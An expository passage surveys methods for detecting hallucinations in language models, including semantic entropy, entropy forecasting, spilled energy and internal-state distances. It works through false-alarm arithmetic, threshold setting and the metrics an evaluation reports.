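*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much free choice weakens warning scores. The researchers wrote 539 sets of matched questions. In each set, one version has a single right answer and another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models.

The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much a system gains by discarding its most uncertain answers first. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding all the wrong answers before any right ones. All 16 uncertainty scores did worse on questions with several right answers. The ratio fell from 0.593 to 0.405 for mean token entropy and from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy. It fell most, from 0.611 to 0.262, for asking the model to state its own confidence.

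The study did not include top-K mass, but it cites an earlier result that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the most likely answer falls while the total for all valid answers stays about the same. This suggests that top-K mass should stay high until there are more valid answers than the top K tokens can cover.

Uncertainty scores tended to fall, however, when the researchers removed the details needed to identify what a question was about, although the right response was to ask for clarification. A sharp distribution can therefore mean that the model has settled on one reading of a vague question.

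*Hallucination Basins*, by Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), proposes that the number of valid answers determines how well hallucinations can be detected. The researchers used internal states rather than output probabilities. They averaged the states for truthful and hallucinated examples separately, then scored new examples by their distance from each average. In four models with one to three billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.99 on short factual questions from HaluEval, but only 0.51 to 0.68 on summaries, which can be correct in many different ways.

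The pattern did not hold in the two larger models. On the same factual questions, the AUROC was 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 for Mistral-7B. Both models reached 0.94 on TruthfulQA, where the theory predicts that true and false answers will overlap. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, three of the small models reached a suspicious 1.000 within the first three layers, which suggests that the examples differed in wording or format as well as in truth.

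The theory also doesn't match the measurements well. Its central theorem sets a lower limit on how varied truthful states are relative to hallucinated ones, and this limit rises with the number of valid answers. Summaries allow more valid answers than factual questions, but their measured ratio was lower, at 1.0 to 1.5 compared with 1.8 to 10. The theorem includes a constant that can differ between models, so these figures don't disprove it. The matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?* are better evidence, because they change the number of answers while keeping the subject the same.

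### Forecasting how much uncertainty should remain

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more knowledge. In REAL sampling, Chang and colleagues try to separate the two with a forecaster that estimates how much entropy would remain in an infinitely large model.

To train the forecaster, they ran seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia and the web, and recorded each model's entropy at every word. The forecaster reads the preceding text and predicts a curve for how entropy falls with model size. A simple version of the curve, which predicted entropy about as well as the more complex one they used, is

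e(s) = z + b(a₁/√x + a₂/x)

Here s is the logarithm of the model's size, and x is a rescaled version of s. As the model grows, the terms in brackets shrink to zero, so z is the entropy that would remain. Training fits the forecaster's curves to the seven recorded entropies, so no one has to label any text as true or false. The risk score is the writing model's predicted entropy minus z.

The forecaster is too small to store most facts, such as who wrote each film. Chang and colleagues expect it to learn rougher patterns, such as that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low just before a name. It therefore mostly recognizes places where an error is likely. The method also assumes that entropy falls towards its ideal level as models grow, which is only approximately true. The largest model had lower entropy than the smallest in 90.2% of contexts, and even an infinitely large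 model could have gaps in its training data.

The forecaster's risk score added little to perplexity as a way to detect hallucinations. Chang and colleagues trained classifiers on perplexity alone, then on perplexity and the risk score together. In one test, the classifier picked the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage from four options, where guessing would give 25% accuracy. Adding the risk score raised accuracy from 37.4% to 39.3%. On a set of true and false statements, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%, and on a third set it fell from 52.8% to 52.1%. In the first two tests, the researchers averaged the scores over whole sentences, which may have hidden a signal that lasts only one or two tokens.

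The risk estimate also drifts down as a text gets longer, because models' predictions become more certain with more context. Chang and colleagues limit this drift by giving the forecaster only the last 40 tokens during generation.

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

Semantic entropy removes the false alarms that come from wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, using a second language model to judge whether each answer implied the other. The method adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy of the totals. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are equally likely, ordinary entropy over the three answers is 1.58 bits, but semantic entropy is 0.

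Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording of whole answers. Neither figure is for next-token entropy.

The method takes a lot of computation. It generates ten extra answers and compares each new one with one member of every existing group. This takes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison runs in both directions, so 45 comparisons can require up to 90 judgments. For biographies, the researchers first split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

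The grouping can also create false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. It would also flag the desert question if the ten samples named different animals, since Farquhar and colleagues do not try to distinguish missing knowledge from a free choice among valid answers.

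Other methods try to identify why the sampled answers disagree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second model to judge from those answers whether the question was unclear or the first model lacked knowledge. When the researchers clarified the questions, uncertainty fell sharply for those labeled unclear but changed little for those labeled as knowledge gaps, which suggests the labels were often right.

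*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also finds that information about a question's ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, but its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, describes methods that need repeated runs or extra models as too slow for real-time use.

### Comparing successive steps

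*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, by Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), avoids both repeated sampling and training. It compares two numbers from successive steps:

spilled energy = log Σₖ exp(zᵢ₊₁(k)) − zᵢ(xᵢ)

The last term is the logit of the token written at step i. The first term combines all the logits at the next step. Minut and colleagues interpret both as measures of how plausible the text is up to and including that token, so the two should in theory be equal. They treat a large difference as a sign of error. The formula also appears in the paper with the opposite sign, but this version fits the paper's finding that wrong answers score higher.

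They compared the score with "logit confidence", the raw logit of the written token, on nine sets of tasks. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Model | Logit confidence | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.57 | 0.69 |
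| Gemma 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Spilled energy scored 0.79 to 0.92 on TriviaQA but only 0.48 to 0.55 on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The raw logit is also a weak baseline. On one task it scored 0.26 for the instruction-tuned Llama model, so it ranked most pairs backwards, and reversing it would have given 0.74.

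A more useful comparison would be with the token's ordinary probability, because spilled energy already contains it. Rearranging the formula gives

spilled energy = −log p(xᵢ) + (Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ)

where L is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits at a step. The first part is high whenever the model writes an improbable token. The second part is the change in the overall level of the logits, which, as with LogTokU, can shift without changing any probability. Minut and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that training does not force the two quantities to agree. The score may still be useful in practice, but these results don't show how much the second part adds to token probability.

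Flat distributions cause false alarms here too. Minut and colleagues found inflated scores in correct text, mainly on commas, full stops and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible. They therefore score only the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a sentence about Italy's capital. They report that this improved average AUROC by about 24%, to 0.73. Without this step, the average was about 0.59 if they mean a relative gain, or about 0.49, no better than guessing, if they mean percentage points.

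This step also makes the method harder to use during generation, because for open-ended questions a second model finds the answer after the first has finished writing. Even without that step, a token's score would be available one decoding step late, because computing it requires the next step's logits.

### How many alarms are right?

Most tokens are sound, so even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5% of tokens are hallucinated, and that a threshold catches 70% of them while also flagging 25% of sound tokens. In 10,000 tokens, 500 are hallucinated and 9,500 are sound. The detector correctly flags 350 and wrongly flags 2,375, so only 350 of its 2,725 alarms, or about 13%, are right. In general,

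share of alarms that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of tokens that are hallucinated, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of sound tokens that it flags.

These rates are realistic. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80, roughly what Snel and Oh found for entropy at the first token of a hallucinated passage. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer hallucinated tokens. With the same curves, a threshold that flagged just 3.7% of sound tokens would catch only 28% of hallucinated ones, and only 28% of alarms would be right.

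Scoring only certain kinds of token can help more. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 tokens begin an answer or belong to a name or number, and 300 of these are hallucinated. Scoring only these 1,500 raises the share of scored tokens that are hallucinated from 5% to 20%.

| Tokens scored | Sound tokens flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 25% | 350 | 2,375 | 13% |
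| 1,500 names, numbers and answer openings | 25% | 210 | 300 | 41% |
| The same 1,500 | 40% | 210 | 480 | 30% |

The third row is probably closer to practice, because true names and numbers also tend to begin with flatter distributions than commas and word endings do. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, which labels hallucinations by entity and tests 17 models. Scores based on individual token probabilities flagged too many entities as hallucinated. Context-aware scores did better but were still far from ideal.

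Restricting the tokens also makes the detector miss more hallucinated ones. In this example, it never scores 200 of the 500 hallucinated tokens, so it catches 42% of the total instead of 70%. The loss may be smaller in practice if the skipped tokens belong to false claims that also contain a flagged name or number. Measuring this would require counting the false claims caught rather than the false tokens.

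### Setting a threshold

A threshold that works for one model can fail on another, so Fazli and colleagues' decoder needs a separate threshold for each. Instruction tuning, temperature and the choice of K also change the scores.

Minut and colleagues note that the size of spilled energy depends on the subject, with sharp peaks in mathematics and flatter values in film reviews. Even if a detector's error rates were the same for every task, the share of false alarms would still depend on how common hallucinations are. If a detector catches 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 25% of the others, about 41% of its alarms are right when one token in five is hallucinated, but only 3% are right when one in a hundred is.

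The safest approach is to label a sample of the model's own output on the intended task, choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and set the threshold to give that rate. A second labeled sample should then be used to check it. With 1,000 non-hallucinated tokens and a true rate of 2%, the measured rate would usually fall between about 1.1% and 2.9%. Neighboring tokens have related scores, so the sample would need to be larger to achieve this precision. The acceptable rate depends on what the system does after an alarm, since an unnecessary search may add a second of delay while an unnecessary refusal withholds a correct answer.

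### What to report besides AUROC

AUROC does not change with the proportion of hallucinated tokens, so it can't show how many alarms will be false. A useful evaluation also reports that proportion and, at a stated threshold, the share of hallucinations caught and the share of alarms that are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve, which Chang and colleagues use, summarizes those two shares across all thresholds.

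False alarms per response matter too. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a fully correct 200-token answer would contain two false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, 87% of such answers would contain at least one. For a detector that runs during generation, the evaluation should also report the delay before each alarm, which Itkin measured in tokens.

If the system withholds uncertain answers, rejection accuracy is the most direct measure. Farquhar and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the answers left after the system rejects a given share, and average it over many shares to get a single number. This number also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. The prediction rejection ratio reduces that problem by comparing the score with random and perfect rejection, but readers still need the actual accuracy to know how many wrong answers a user would see.
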